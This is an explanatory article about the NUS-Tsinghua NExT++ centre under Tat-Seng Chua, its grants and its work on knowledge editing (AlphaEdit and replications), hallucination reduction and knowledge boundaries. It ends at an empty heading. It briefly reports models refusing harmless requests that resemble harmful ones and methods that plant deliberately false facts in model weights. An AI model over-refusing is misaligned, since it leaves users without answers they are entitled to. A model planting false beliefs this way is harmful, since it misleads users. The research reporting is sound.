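# Tat-Seng Chua's NExT++ centre and its turn from multimedia search to trustworthy language models

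## The centre's record: from live media search to responsible AI

NExT++ is a joint research centre of the National University of Singapore (NUS) and Tsinghua University in Beijing. Computer scientists Tat-Seng Chua of NUS and Maosong Sun of Tsinghua have directed it since its launch in 2010. The centre first worked on searching live media, such as sensor feeds and online forums, and then moved into recommender systems and image and video analysis. Since about 2023, a growing part of its work has concerned whether people can rely on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

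A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. People use it to answer questions and carry out tasks. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output. What the model has learned about the world is spread across those weights, not stored as entries that someone could look up and correct. This is one reason it is hard to eliminate hallucinations, which are claims in the output that are presented as fact but are false, outdated or unsupported by the input.

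Chua and his collaborators have worked on the problem in four ways. Knowledge editing changes a few of a model's weights so that it gives a new answer about a chosen fact. They also train models to hallucinate less, including multimodal models, which handle images, audio or video as well as text. Research on knowledge boundaries tries to distinguish what a model can answer correctly from what it cannot, so that the model can admit when it doesn't know. Safety alignment aims to make models decline harmful requests without declining harmless ones that resemble them.

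### Founding and the first decade

The centre's original aim in 2010 was "extreme search", meaning search for data that web search engines of the time did not index, above all continuous streams from sensors, mobile devices, blogs and forums. IMDA's launch announcement, *NUS Partners Tsinghua University to Set Up New Centre to Advance Frontiers* (2010), explains that the N in the centre's name stands for NUS, Ex for "extreme" and T for Tsinghua. A Singapore government programme for digital media put in S$10 million over five years, and contributions in kind from the two universities brought the total to about S$20 million. The founders planned for 25 principal investigators and more than 150 graduate students and researchers, at one site in Singapore and another in Beijing.

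They divided the research into four areas. Live media search involved filtering and retrieving information from thousands of sensors, together with related news, calendars and e-mail. Live forum search covered opinion mining and question answering over multilingual discussion boards. The other two areas covered infrastructure, namely distributed networks to sample and move the sensor data, and databases able to index millions of live streams and answer queries about place and time. The applications IMDA listed included traffic monitoring and summaries of public sentiment. Everyone saw access to the data as the main difficulty. The question of whether a machine's answer was true hardly arose, because the system would return the forum post or camera feed and leave the reader to judge it.

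Nine years later, the plan had changed a good deal. NUS School of Computing's *Research Centre* (2019), a directory of the school's centres, lists three areas for NExT++: combining different kinds of data from several sources, inferring relations between objects in video, and recommendation. The description under "Recommendation" is about distributed systems and extreme databases, and is apparently left over from the founding plan. The directory reports over 50 researchers and already calls the centre "NUS-Tsinghua-Southampton", after the University of Southampton in England. Southampton therefore joined before the work on LLMs began, so its arrival is not evidence of a turn towards AI safety. Usage has varied since then, with Tsinghua including all three universities in the name and Chua's staff page at NUS still describing a centre of two.

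### Recommenders, and the step to conversation

The best-known work of the middle period was on recommendation. *Neural Collaborative Filtering*, a 2017 paper by Xiangnan He, Lizi Liao, Chua and colleagues, starts from the standard technique of its day, which gives every user u a list of numbers p_u and every item i a list of numbers q_i. The user's predicted interest in the item is the inner product of the two lists, found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. The paper replaces that fixed formula with a neural network f, so the predicted score is f(p_u, q_i), and the system learns f itself from records of what people clicked on or watched.

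*KGAT*, a 2019 paper by Xiang Wang, He, Chua and colleagues, added facts about the items by joining the record of users' choices to a knowledge graph, a network of statements such as "this film has that director". The model combines information about each user or item with information from its neighbours in the network, and learns how much weight to give each link. It can therefore recommend a film to a viewer who liked another by the same director, even if few people have watched both.

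A system like KGAT stores each fact as a link in a graph, so someone who finds the wrong director there can correct the link and run the system again. An LLM has no such link to change, and much of the centre's later work on editing and hallucination can be read as an attempt to regain some of that control.

Yang Deng, who has written many papers with Chua, describes in Deng (2025), *Research Statement*, how work on conversational systems led from recommenders to LLMs. A conversational recommender has to decide at every turn whether to suggest something or ask another question about the user's taste, and Deng's early work treated both choices as one learned policy. PACIFIC, a 2022 dataset and method that Deng and Chua worked on together, applied the idea to questions about financial tables and text, with the system asking for clarification when a question is ambiguous. After ChatGPT appeared,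 the same researchers tested how well LLMs could clarify a vague request, steer a conversation towards a target, or deal with someone whose aims conflicted with the system's own. In a further paper, they attached a small trainable model to a large one to pick the next conversational move, which the large model then puts into words.

A system that must determine when to ask a question needs some estimate of what information it is missing. Recognising a question it cannot answer is a short step further, and is the subject of a 2024 paper on unknown questions by Deng, Chua and colleagues. Another 2024 paper, on recommenders that explain their suggestions in conversation, belongs to both the earlier and later periods of the centre's work. Deng lists it under factual errors because a persuasive explanation may be untrue.

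The same statement helps to date the change roughly. Deng cites eleven papers on factual errors, harmful content and knowledge boundaries. Chua co-authored eight of them, one from 2023, two from 2024 and five from 2025. This is one collaborator's selection, so it is only a rough guide to the rate of increase, but the upward trend fits the rest of the record.

### What the grants show

Chua's staff page, NUS School of Computing's *CHUA Tat Seng*, lists the funding for each project.

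| Years | Project | Funder | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–18 | NExT++: web intelligence and user empowerment | National Research Foundation (NRF) | S$12 million |
| 2021–23 | Sea-NExT Joint Lab | Sea Group, a Singapore internet company | S$2 million |
| 2021–23 | Learning and reasoning for retrieval with knowledge graphs | DSTA, Singapore's defence technology agency | S$750,000 |
| 2021–23 | Investment decisions with retrieval-augmented LLMs | AIDF, a digital finance institute | S$888,000 |
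| 2024–25 | Investment decisions with retrieval-augmented LLMs | AIDF | S$500,000 |
| 2025–28 | Trustworthy multimodal foundation models, using many agents | NRF and IMDA | S$4.9 million |

The grant for trustworthy models is larger than the four grants of 2021 to 2025 combined, which total about S$4.1 million, but only about two-fifths of what the centre received in 2015. The 2015 funding and the grant for trustworthy models both came from the National Research Foundation, with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the state agency for the digital sector. The centre's turn from web intelligence to trust therefore has official financial backing as well as the researchers' interest.

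The title of one finance project on the list, which began in 2021, mentions "retrieval-augmented" LLMs, meaning models that look up documents before they answer. The phrase would have been early for that year, so the title may well have been reworded later. If so, the list makes the centre's interest in LLMs look older than it was.

The selected publications on the same page suggest a late and fairly sharp change. The NUS School of Computing lists eleven papers for Chua, not counting one duplicate. Eight date from 2017 or 2019 and deal with recommendation, images, video or stock prediction. The other three date from 2024 and 2025, and two of those concern reliability: AlphaEdit, a method for editing facts in language models, and RLHF-V, which uses human corrections to reduce hallucination in multimodal models.

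### The 2026 workshop, and how far the turn goes

In April 2026 the centre held its annual workshop, titled "Responsible AI", in Singapore. The programme, NExT's *Responsible AI* (2026), opens with a four-day "sandpit", an intensive meeting where researchers from different fields draft joint proposals. Chua organised the sandpit with Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, and with RAi UK, a British research programme on responsible AI. The proposals dealt with adapting a British model of AI assurance (roughly, checking and documenting that a system is fit for use) to other cultures. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua–NUS–Southampton Centre for Extreme Search (NExT++) holds 12th workshop on responsible AI* reports that nearly 170 people from seven countries attended the workshop. Hall spoke on the unintended consequences of AI and called for stronger governance of its risks.

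The rest of the timetable ranged much more widely than the title suggests. The session on responsible AI was followed by seventeen individual talks on agents, healthcare, search and personalisation, and robotics. Four have safety, auditing, trust or reliability in their titles. One of these dealt with how a model's safety can drift during fine-tuning, and another with auditing LLMs through verifiable computation. The other thirteen included talks on decentralised information retrieval, personalisation and memory, and a simulated hospital staffed by agents. According to Tsinghua University, younger researchers presented work on financial technology and recommender systems.

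At the close, Wei Ji of Nanjing University announced another workshop, to be held in Suzhou on 23 and 24 October 2026. NExT published no theme for it, and if it took place, no public report of it is easy to find.

The centre's own account of its aims is similarly mixed. An undated copy of the NExT Research Centre's home page, hosted on another site, lists six topics, starting with "AI Safety: From RL to Model Edit and Guardrail" (RL is reinforcement learning, training by reward). Personalisation and recommendation come fifth, and financial technology sixth. The finance work is also recent. The AIDF grants ran until 2025, and Chua was a general co-chair of that year's ACM conference on AI in finance. The centre now presents its work under the heading of trust, which is also one of its main subjects, but it would be less accurate to call the centre an AI safety laboratory.

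"Safety" also has a fairly narrow meaning here. Most of the work concerns whether a model's statements are correct and whether it refuses harmful requests. Loss of human control over advanced AI, a central worry in much of the safety field, does not appear in the list of topics or the talk titles.

### Collaborators and credit

Many of Chua's collaborators on this work are former members of the centre who now hold posts elsewhere. Xiang Wang did a doctorate at NExT++ under Chua from 2014 to 2019, with Xiangnan He as a mentor, and stayed as a research fellow until 2022. Wang is now a professor at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC). Xiangnan He is also a professor there and leads its Lab for Data Science (USTC Lab for Data Science, *Xiangnan He*). Yang Deng was a research fellow at NUS from April 2023 to June 2024 and has been an assistant professor at Singapore Management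 University (SMU) since July 2024, according to Deng's curriculum vitae (2026). Lizi Liao, who co-wrote the 2017 recommender paper, also teaches at SMU and works on conversational search and recommendation.

Other researchers also link these lines of work. Junfeng Fang, the first author of AlphaEdit, had already written a 2023 paper with Chua, Wang, He and An Zhang, according to the dblp bibliography. It was about explaining the predictions of graph neural networks, the family of models that includes KGAT. Zhang later co-authored three safety papers with Deng and Chua in 2025. Moxin Li is the first author of their 2025 survey of knowledge boundaries and also worked on the paper about unknown questions.

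Credit is easy to misattribute in a network like this. AlphaEdit won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and the university's notice, NUS School of Computing's *Prof Chua Tat Seng Receives Outstanding Paper Award at ICLR 2025*, congratulated Chua on "his paper". A longer feature, NUS School of Computing's *Up-to-date AI Without the Side Effects* (2025), described a method that Chua developed "in collaboration with" researchers from USTC. The conference record for *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) lists eight authors, with Fang and Houcheng Jiang first and Chua last. Both lead authors give USTC as their first affiliation, and the corresponding authors, who answer for the paper, are also at USTC. USTC's Lab for Data Science lists *AlphaEdit* among its own publications, beside profiles of Wang and He.

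In computer science, the first authors have usually done most of the work, and the last author is commonly a senior researcher who supervised or supported it. On that reading, the paper belongs at least as much to USTC as to NUS. But several members of the team came through Chua's centre, including Wang, He and the fourth author, Yunshan Ma, a former doctoral student of Chua's and postdoctoral fellow at NExT++ who is now at Singapore Management University. According to Deng's profile at Singapore Management University, Deng worked at NExT++ with both Chua and See-Kiong Ng, another NUS professor. "Chua's group" is a convenient label for people from several laboratories in two countries.

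### Chua's public position

Chua has said little publicly about the risks of AI. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, came out of a meeting in Chua's own city on 26 April 2025, in the same week as the conference that honoured AlphaEdit. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended the meeting. The statement names three contributors from NUS, Anthony Tung, Bryan Low and Mohan Kankanhalli, but not Chua. Chua's name is also absent from the second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), although Kankanhalli and two people from Tsinghua sat on its steering committee.

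We can conclude little from the absence, because the lists record who took part in a process, and a researcher may stay away from a meeting for many reasons. Chua's staff page does list "Responsible AI: Trust and Safety of AI" as one of four research interests, along with multimodal data, multimodal foundation models, and conversational search and recommendation. Beyond such short entries, readers have to infer Chua's views from the centre's documents and from papers with many co-authors, in which no sentence can safely be attributed to Chua alone.

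## Proof and replication: editing facts in a model's weights

AlphaEdit, the method that won the 2025 award, is a form of knowledge editing, which takes far less computation than retraining a model. The weights that an edit changes also help produce answers to other questions, so the edit can damage those answers. AlphaEdit comes with a proof that, under certain conditions, an edit does not change a chosen set of facts. Other researchers have since tested how far the proof holds in working models, and whether knowledge editing corrects hallucinations at all.

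### Keys, values and accumulated damage

An LLM splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Each layer includes a feed-forward network, which multiplies the activation by one matrix of weights, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, W.

Editing methods treat W as a store of keys and values. The key k is the list of numbers that goes into W, and the value v = Wk is what comes out. If the input is about where the latest Olympic Games took place, the key encodes the subject and the question, and the value encodes the answer. To change the answer from Tokyo to Paris, the method has to alter W so that the same key gives a different value.

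ROME (2022) and MEMIT (2023), two methods by Kevin Meng and colleagues, do this in three steps. They first find the layers that matter by adding noise to the model's activations and restoring them bit by bit, to see which ones bring back the original answer. Next they search for a value v* that would make the model give the new answer. Then they calculate a change Δ to W. In simplified form, ROME's change for a single fact is

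Δ = (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

This gives the right value for k, but it also shifts the output for every other key that overlaps with k. MEMIT handles many facts at once. It stacks the new keys in a matrix K₁ and their target values in V₁, does the same for a sample of old facts (K₀ and V₀), and picks the Δ that minimises the total error on both:

‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

The formula gives the old facts some protection but still allows a little damage to them in return for a better fit to the new ones. In sequential editing, where one batch of edits follows another in the same model, the damage adds up. In one example, Fang and colleagues edited GPT2-XL, a small model from 2019, to place Lower Assam, a region of India, in Romania. After editing with MEMIT, the model's description of how to get there turned into repetitions of "Mediterranean" and "Marine". The AlphaEdit version wrote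 readable sentences, although one wrongly named Bari as the capital of Romania.

### The projection

AlphaEdit drops the second error term and instead uses null-space projection, which allows only changes that have no effect on the old facts. It first estimates K₀ by running 100,000 facts from Wikipedia through the model and collecting their keys.

The next is to compute K₀K₀ᵀ, a much smaller square matrix. Its eigenvectors are directions in the space of keys, and each eigenvalue measures how strongly the sampled facts use that direction. An eigenvalue of zero means that they do not use it at all. With the zero-eigenvalue eigenvectors as the columns of a matrix Û, the projection is P = ÛÛᵀ. Multiplying a proposed change by P removes everything except the unused directions, so ΔPK₀ = 0, and therefore

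(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ = V₀

However large the edit, the sampled facts keep their values. Among the changes that remain possible, AlphaEdit picks the one that minimises

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

The first term is the error on the new facts. The second discourages large changes, and the third protects facts edited in earlier batches, whose keys are in Kₚ. If R = V₁ − WK₁ is the gap between the target values and the current ones, the solution is

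ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. P depends only on the old facts, so one calculation serves for all later edits. In the authors' timings on LLaMA3, a batch of 100 edits took 223.2 seconds with AlphaEdit and 222.5 with MEMIT.

An example with two weights shows the effect. Let W = [3 5], and let the protected key be (1, 0), which gives an output of 3. The new key is (1, 1), which gives 3 + 5 = 8, and its target is 10. The smallest change that reaches 10 is [1 1], but this turns W into [4 6] and moves the protected output from 3 to 4. Under the projection, only the second weight can change, because the protected key's second entry is 0. A change of [0 2] gives W = [3 7], which reaches 10 and leaves the protected output at 3.

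AlphaEdit's own formula makes a smaller change because it penalises large ones. If the second weight changes by d, the formula minimises (d − 2)² + d², so d = 1. The update is [0 1], and the output for the new key reaches only 9. For a single edit with no earlier ones to protect, the update closes a fraction s/(1 + s) of the gap, where s is the squared length of the part of the new key that survives the projection. Here s is 1, so the update closes half the gap. If the new key were (1, 0), the same as the protected key, s would be zero and no edit would be possible. This is a problem if the mistake to be corrected is among the protected facts.

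### The authors' results

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits, in batches of 100, to the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's LLaMA3 and to two older models, GPT-J and GPT2-XL. One of their benchmarks, Counterfact, consists of deliberately false edits, such as changing the country of the Mexican municipality of Acolman to Poland. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. Specificity is the share of neighbouring facts, such as the country Cancún is in, for which the model still gives the correct answer a higher probability than the false one.

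On LLaMA3, AlphaEdit's efficacy was 98.90%, against 65.65% for MEMIT. The advantage was much smaller on GPT-J, where MEMIT reached 98.55%. AlphaEdit lowered specificity on LLaMA3 from 89.48% to 67.88%, meaning the edited model preferred a wrong answer on about a third of the neighbouring facts, up from about a tenth. MEMIT lowered specificity further, to 51.56%.

This is consistent with the proof, which covers only the sampled facts. A neighbour's key can lie partly in directions that none of them use. Cutting the sample to a tenth of its size lowered specificity on LLaMA3 to 56.12%, while efficacy stayed above 95%. Even the sampled facts are only approximately protected, because eigenvalues in a real model are rarely exactly zero. AlphaEdit treats those up to 0.01 as zero, which leaves ΔPK₀ small but not zero.

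*BetaEdit* (2026) measured the resulting leak on LLaMA3 over 2,000 sequential edits. The leak grew as the edits accumulated and was often larger than MEMIT's. The choice of sample matters as well as its size. In *Moir* (2026), protecting keys from Wikipedia text left Alibaba's Qwen3 with scores near zero in mathematics and coding, whereas an alternative sample kept them close to their original level. LLaMA3 was stable with either sample. Both papers propose replacements for parts of AlphaEdit, which is a reason to treat their criticism with caution, but the leak follows directly from the cut-off that Fang and colleagues disclose in a footnote.

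AlphaEdit's headline gain of 36.7% has been explained in three ways. In the abstract by Fang and colleagues, it is the average improvement when other editing methods adopt the projection. In the paper's introduction, it is AlphaEdit's average lead over the best competing methods, and in the article by NUS School of Computing, it is the lead over the next-best method on LLaMA3 alone. The results section has other averages, including leads of 12.54% in efficacy and 16.78% on reworded prompts.

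The size of the gain also depends on the method used for comparison. The paper's efficacy gain of 32.85 points on LLaMA3 is the gap to a method called RECT. Ordinary fine-tuning scored higher than RECT on that measure, 83.33% against 66.05%, but it made the model's writing far more repetitive.

### The 2026 replication

In June 2026, two independent researchers, Suresh and Hariharan, published *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, which tested these results using AlphaEdit's official code. They closely reproduced the main scores, with an efficacy of 99.25% and a specificity of 68.96% on LLaMA3.

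Suresh and Hariharan could not reproduce the scores for generated text. Consistency, which measures how closely the model's writing about an edited subject resembles a relevant Wikipedia text, was 3.44 on LLaMA3, against 32.40 in the original. Editing can't explain the whole gap, because the unedited model also scored only 3.55 in the replication, against 24.14 in the original. They suspected the function that generates text, which seemed to mishandle batches of prompts of different lengths. Replacing it brought the unedited model's score closer to the published one, but the edited models still produced incoherent text. They could not tell whether the remaining fault lies in the code or in AlphaEdit itself.

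The original tests stopped at 3,000 edits, and Suresh and Hariharan continued to 10,000. The table gives efficacy on Counterfact, in per cent.

| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 8B | 7.80 | 99.25 | 49.02 | 69.35 |
| GPT-J | 15.70 | 99.80 | 48.28 | 97.83 |
| GPT2-XL | 22.10 | 99.50 | 49.22 | 48.48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.20 | 97.45 | 48.24 | 47.51 |

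Efficacy only compares the probabilities of two answers, so 49% is about chance. Specificity was also near 50% for all four models at 5,000 edits, so the models appeared to have lost both the new facts and the old ones.

Accumulating damage doesn't easily explain the recovery, because another 5,000 edits should not then bring GPT-J back to 97.83%. LLaMA3's scores on general tests don't fit that explanation either. Its F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) for recognising sentiment in film reviews was 0.98 before editing and still 0.86 after 5,000 edits, but had fallen to 0.38 by 10,000 edits, when efficacy had partly recovered. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real or a product of the evaluation. A fault in the measurements at 5,000 edits could explain much of the pattern.

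The decline in LLaMA3's general abilities is better supported, because it appears across several tests and successive checkpoints. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 0.61 to 0.52 after 5,000 edits and 0.11 after 10,000. The replication did not test MEMIT or other competing methods over as many edits, so it shows that AlphaEdit's protection has a limit, but not that any other method preserves these abilities for longer.

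Suresh and Hariharan also tested refusals with XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that resemble them. LLaMA3's F1 score was 0.84 before editing and again at 5,000 edits, with a low of 0.70 in between. At 6,000 edits it dropped to 0.33 and stayed there, even though the edits concerned ordinary facts. If the F1 score is an average over the two types of request, a model that responds the same way to every prompt would score about 0.33 on a balanced test. So LLaMA3 had probably stopped telling the two types apart, but the score would be about the same whether it refused everything or complied with everything. The finding also rests on this one model, since the other three scored no more than 0.42 before any editing. Researchers at Chua's centre have separately used the same projection to improve refusals (see the safety tests below).

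Results on newer models were mixed. AlphaEdit worked well on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, where efficacy was 99.80% and specificity fell only from 84.01% to 79.97%. It failed on Microsoft's Phi-3 and Google's Gemma-2, with efficacies of 48.85% and 45.25%. Suresh and Hariharan had to choose the layers and settings for these models themselves, so poor tuning may have contributed to the failures.

The Phi-3 result is difficult to interpret in any case. When they gave the unedited model the prompt "The capital of France is", it rated Berlin slightly more probable than Paris, so the efficacy test could show little about the edit. Their explanation for Gemma-2 is more specific. That model rescales the output of each feed-forward network before passing it on, and AlphaEdit does not account for this when it calculates the target value. They suggest that the rescaling may also undermine the protection of old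 facts. This is doubtful, because if an edit leaves the output for a protected key unchanged, rescaling that output would give the same result as before.

### Longer texts and conflicting facts

AlphaEdit suits facts that fit in a few words. *AnyEdit* (Jiang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), which Chua also co-authored, reports that AlphaEdit performs poorly once the new text exceeds about 100 tokens. Like ROME and MEMIT, AlphaEdit adjusts the activation of one token in the prompt, and that token's influence fades over a long answer. Code and mathematical derivations are harder still, because the unedited model gives the desired text a very low probability.

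AnyEdit divides the new text into chunks. It adjusts the activation at the end of each chunk to make the next one more probable, given the question and everything before it, and then updates the weights to match. The method is justified by the chain rule of mutual information, under which the information a question carries about a whole answer is the sum of the information it carries about each chunk, given the earlier ones. Jiang and colleagues report an average improvement of 21.5% over competing methods, on material that included passages of up to 458 tokens. However, their scores measure how closely the output resembles the target text, so a derivation with one wrong symbol can still score highly. Tian, He and colleagues (2026), in *AnyEdit++*, object that chunks of fixed length cut across the logic of a text, and they instead choose boundaries according to how improbable the next words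 are under the model. AnyEdit can also split text at the ends of sentences, which partly answers the objection.

Conflicting facts are a separate problem. The toy example showed an extreme case, in which the new key equals a protected one. In *AlphaEdit+*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), none of whom worked on the original, argue that AlphaEdit becomes brittle when new facts conflict with protected or previously edited ones. They loosen the projection to allow some movement in protected directions, give earlier edits adjustable weights, and smooth out target values that are inconsistent with one another. In their tests, AlphaEdit+ beats AlphaEdit both on difficult cases they constructed and on the standard benchmarks. Loosening the projection gives up the exact guarantee, although AlphaEdit's guarantee was only approximate in practice.

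### Whether editing corrects hallucinations

A planted falsehood is a convenient test because the model is unlikely to have given that answer already. But people want editing to correct real mistakes, and benchmarks made of true facts often don't check that the model was wrong before the edit. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that an unedited Llama 2 model correctly answered between 37% and 61% of the questions on three popular datasets.

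They therefore built HalluEditBench from questions that each model had answered wrongly, and tested seven editing methods on about 2,000 of these per model. One form of fine-tuning, which had scored close to 100% on the older datasets, corrected only around 60% of the errors in two of the three models. MEMIT's score dropped similarly. Most methods also made the models worse at questions that required reasoning from the corrected fact, such as where the new chief scientist of a company was born.

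A second criticism concerns how researchers score the answers. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) criticise teacher forcing, in which the tester supplies the correct words so far and checks only whether the model predicts the next one. Testers also commonly cut the answer off at the length of the correct one, which hides anything the model would have written next. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics, then kept repeating the name. Under ordinary question-answering conditions, average success fell from about 96% to 38.5%. After 1,000 edits made one at a time, every method except one form of fine-tuning was almost unusable.

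Neither study included AlphaEdit, and Yang and colleagues made their edits one at a time, which is a harsher test than AlphaEdit's batches of 100. The criticism of scoring still applies, since a model can get a perfect efficacy score on Counterfact without generating any text. In *Capacity Allocation at the Source*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) respond to such problems by also requiring an exact match in freely generated text and measuring how much editing shifts the model's output probabilities on unrelated prompts.

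Fang and colleagues also tested AlphaEdit on harder material. On a dataset of facts recently added to Wikidata, an online database, it succeeded in 96.10% of edits after they filtered out cases with abnormally large activations that might have destabilised the model. On MQuAKE, a test of reasoning from edited facts, it scored 5.03 with GPT-J, which was higher than MEMIT's 3.35 but very low.

A simpler alternative is to put the correct fact in the prompt and leave the weights alone. In Huang and colleagues' tests, this corrected more errors than any method that changed the weights, and it was the only approach that improved answers to reworded questions by more than a little. But the model easily gave up the correct answer when a user disputed it.

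## Training experiments: fewer hallucinations and admitted ignorance

Knowledge editing fixes chosen facts after someone has spotted each mistake. Chua and his collaborators have also tried to change how a model behaves in general, so that it makes fewer unfounded claims about images and admits when it has no answer. Most of these studies retrain the model a little, and one uses only prompts.

### Correcting descriptions of images

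A multimodal model may describe people walking along an empty street in a photograph, because people and streets often appear together. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) found hallucinations in 45.9% of answers even from GPT-4V, OpenAI's image model at the time. The paper appeared in 2024 at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, with Tianyu Yu of Tsinghua as first author and Chua as last. According to the paper's contribution statement, Yu was responsible for the training algorithm, and Chua was one of four senior researchers who gave guidance.

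Developers often reduce such errors with preference training, which uses pairs of answers with one marked as better. People usually choose the better one by ranking whole answers. That is hard when one answer mentions a chair that isn't there and the other gives the wrong time for a clock. If both give the wrong time, ranking them doesn't provide the right one.

Yu and colleagues collected answers from Muffin, an open multimodal model, to about 1,400 prompts. They asked annotators to rewrite only the wrong segments. The corrected answers averaged 64 words, with two or three corrections each. Of the corrections, 41.2% concerned objects, 20.3% positions and 16.5% numbers.

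Each correction gives a pair, the original answer y_l and the corrected answer y_w, which differ only where the original was wrong. The training method adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

−log σ(β[log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))])

Here π(y) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to answer y, and π_ref(y) is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls when the corrected answer gains probability relative to the original answer.

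Standard DPO counts every token equally. RLHF-V counts each token in a corrected segment five times, then divides by the weighted length so that long answers gain no advantage. In a 60-token answer with 10 corrected tokens, this raises the corrections' share of the weight from a sixth to half.

The 34.8% drop in hallucination reported in the abstract covers only errors about objects. The share of answers with such errors fell from 33.6% to 21.9% on MHumanEval, a 146-question test checked by people. The share with errors of any kind fell by about a quarter, from 74.7% to 55.5%.

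The corrections produced only part of the improvement. The researchers also fine-tuned Muffin on VQAv2, a set of human-labelled questions about images, and stopped cropping training images at random, since a crop can remove an object that the text mentions. Fine-tuning on VQAv2 alone lowered the overall rate to 65.1%, half of the total fall. It did not reduce object errors, however, so the improvement there came from the corrections. The fivefold weighting added little. With standard DPO, the overall rate was 57.5%, a difference of about three answers in 146.

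The training also made the model slightly less useful. On LLaVA Bench, where GPT-4 grades the answers, the score for detailed description fell from 79.7 to 75.3 and complex reasoning from 97.7 to 91.6, though conversation rose from 89.3 to 93.1.

### Replacing the annotators with a model

Human correction is slow, and new models make new mistakes. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which Chua also co-authored, therefore used an open multimodal model as the labeller. The model in training first answers the same prompt several times, so the candidate answers are similar in style. A language model splits each answer into claims, such as "the clock reads around 11:20", and turns each claim into a yes-or-no question. If the labeller gives "no" a higher probability than "yes", the claim counts as an error. The answer with fewer errors is preferred. After a round of DPO, the process repeats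 with the updated model, for four rounds in all.

Splitting the answers made a large difference. Human evaluators agreed with 96.7% of the resulting pairs, against 66.7% when the labeller scored whole answers.

The table gives the percentage of answers with at least one hallucination. Object HalBench checks only for common objects, so its rates are much lower.

| Model | Object HalBench | MHumanEval, all errors |
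|---|---|---|
| Muffin with RLHF-V | 12.2 | 55.5 |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 54.5 | 67.1 |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B with RLAIF-V | 10.5 | 44.5 |
| OmniLMM 12B | 19.4 | 52.7 |
| OmniLMM 12B with RLAIF-V | 4.5 | 35.6 |
| GPT-4V | 13.6 | 45.9 |

LLaVA 1.5 learned from a larger model, LLaVA-NeXT, and ended up making fewer object errors than the larger model. OmniLMM labelled its own answers, so it could have missed the errors it is most prone to. But people checked the answers on MHumanEval, so the improvement there does not rest only on the model's own labels. On a broader test against GPT-4V, OmniLMM's answers won 58.1% of comparisons on trustworthiness but only 28.3% overall, when helpfulness also counted.

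Yu and colleagues also found that human corrections worked less well than model feedback. After they trained LLaVA 1.5 on the RLHF-V corrections, 28.5% of its answers on Object HalBench still contained hallucinated objects, compared with 10.1% after training on model feedback for the same prompts. They point out that people had corrected answers from a few models whose mistakes differed from LLaVA's. Replacing the preferred answer in each new pair with a human-written one also raised the rate, to 25.7%, perhaps because the model then learned differences in style as well as in accuracy. Preference data can transfer between models, though, as OmniLMM's first round of feedback reduced hallucination in four others.

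Developers have since used RLAIF-V to train a released product, MiniCPM-V 4.5, an open model with 8 billion weights, and have extended the method to video. Chua is not an author of Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), *MiniCPM-V 4.5*, but Yu is the first author and Maosong Sun, the centre's other director, is the last. The report's main results concern efficiency and general performance, so they don't show how much RLAIF-V contributed. Careless image processing remains a danger, because training a model to transcribe text too blurred to read typically teaches it to hallucinate. The developers therefore train the model to infer heavily obscured text from the rest of the page.

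### Four kinds of knowledge

Annotators can check a description against the picture, but a factual question often comes with no such reference, so the model needs to estimate which questions it can answer. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey led by Moxin Li with Deng, Chua and others, tries to define the limits of what a model can answer.

The survey represents a piece of knowledge k by Q_k, the set of all question-and-answer pairs that express it. A tester can try only some of those pairs. The model passes the test for a pair (q, a) if the probability it gives to answer a after question q exceeds a threshold ε. This produces four categories of knowledge.

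| Category | Definition | Illustrative question |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-agnostic known | The model passes on every wording tested | What is the capital of France? |
| Prompt-sensitive known | Some wording works, but at least one tested wording fails | I think Sydney is the capital of Australia. Am I right? |
| Model-specific unknown | People know the answer, but no wording gets it from this model | Who won yesterday's local election? |
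| Model-agnostic unknown | Nobody knows the answer, so Q_k is empty | Which city will host the Olympics in the year 3000? |

The categories are useful because they need different remedies. A better prompt may be enough for prompt-sensitive knowledge, while a model-specific gap calls for a document search, further training or an edit to the weights. If nobody knows the answer, the model should decline or ask what the user means. The survey criticises existing refusal methods for treating the last two categories as one, which leaves users without answers they could have had.

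These categories are hard to separate in practice. A model that fails on twenty wordings of a question might still succeed on the twenty-first, so no finite test can prove that the model lacks a fact. The survey also discusses ambiguous and controversial questions under model-agnostic unknowns, although an ambiguous question usually has several possible answers rather than none.

*Detecting Knowledge Boundary of Vision Large Language Models by Sampling-Based Inference* (2025) describes "considerable debate" over whether a model can report its own limits. The paper's method trains a model to identify those limits, and this worked for two multimodal models on data of the kind used in training.

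### Training on unanswerable questions

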